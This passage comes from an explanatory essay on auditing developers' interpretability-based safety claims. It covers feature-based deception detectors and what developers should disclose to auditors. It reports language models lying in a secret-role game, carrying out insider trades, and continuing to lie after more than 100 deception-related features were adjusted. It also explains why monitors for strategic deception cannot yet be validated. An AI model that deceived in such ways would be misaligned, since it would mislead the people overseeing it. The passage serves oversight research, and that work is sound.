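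Obtaining 50 known lies is much harder. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini models that they were Qwen, a rival model, and had great difficulty getting them to drop the claim. The prompt seemed to have changed what the models believed about themselves, in which case they weren't lying. With less plausible prompts from a common honesty benchmark, telling the models to stop role-playing almost always got them to drop their false claims, so they may have been acting. A statistician who counts either kind of false statement as a lie could get a precise error rate for something other than deception.

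The specialist would ask what "linked to" means, because the feature may respond to stories about liars rather than to the model's own lies. Deception might also involve many features or another layer. To test these possibilities, they could suppress the feature while the model lies, activate it while the model tells the truth, and retrain the autoencoder to see whether the feature reappears.

The scenario resembles a real experiment in *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which placed 38 models in a game where the holder of a secret role could win by lying about it. Every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive during the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, adjusting more than 100 features related to deception never stopped the lying. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop that model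 from mentioning bananas, so the technique itself worked. The results are preliminary, with 2 to 30 game trials per model.

The developer in the invented case might reply that lying in a game is role-play, so a good deception feature should stay inactive. This is reasonable given Smith and colleagues' concerns about role-play, and only better examples could show whether it is right. In a second task, DeLeeuw and colleagues found that unlabelled activations separated answers that carried out insider trades from refusals. But the features that differed most included ones for quantity fields and financial transactions, so the activations may have reflected whether the answer contained a trade rather than whether the model was acting dishonestly.

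The specialist might also question using features at all. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared autoencoder features with raw activations at one layer of Gemma 2 27B and found that the features were not clearly better overall at detecting deception. A classifier trained on raw activations would be a useful second test because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder's features or their labels.

Even together, the three auditors could not establish that the model never deceives strategically. According to Smith and colleagues, researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so nobody can measure how well a detector finds it. Williams and colleagues add that researchers need to clarify what counts as lying and whether models have the mental states that lying requires. Learning the developer's vocabulary would not solve either problem. The auditors could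 report how often the feature detects certain kinds of false statement, and that its performance on strategic deception is unknown.

### Who should be on the team and what developers should disclose

An audit that relies on circuit evidence needs a specialist who can run ablations and compare the developer's technical account with its public summary, and a statistician to design the controls. At least one person should test the same safety claim without using the developer's features, for instance by questioning the model. The team's leader may not need to run experiments but should know enough to follow an argument between the specialist and the developer. De Jong and De Haro point out that the same level of understanding can count as expert in one role and be insufficient in another, so "AI expert" is too vague a description for these roles. A team without a specialist can still report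 failed predictions, but it should say that it has not assessed the explanation behind them.

Developers that cite circuits or features as evidence of safety should give their auditors:

- the claim in both technical and plain causal terms, including which model, layer and kinds of input it covers;
- the predictions they recorded before testing, including those that failed;
- a list of every feature or circuit they examined, not only the ones they reported;
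- the method's success rate on known cases, and how they decided what those cases showed;
- the results of repeating the analysis with different data, settings and training runs.

The last item matters because Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits. They want researchers to routinely report how stable their circuits are.

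Auditors also need to choose and run their own interventions, which they can do while the weights stay on the developer's computers. If the developer insists on running the tests itself, auditors can still choose the prompts and the components to remove, but they have to trust the developer to run the tests as asked and report every result.
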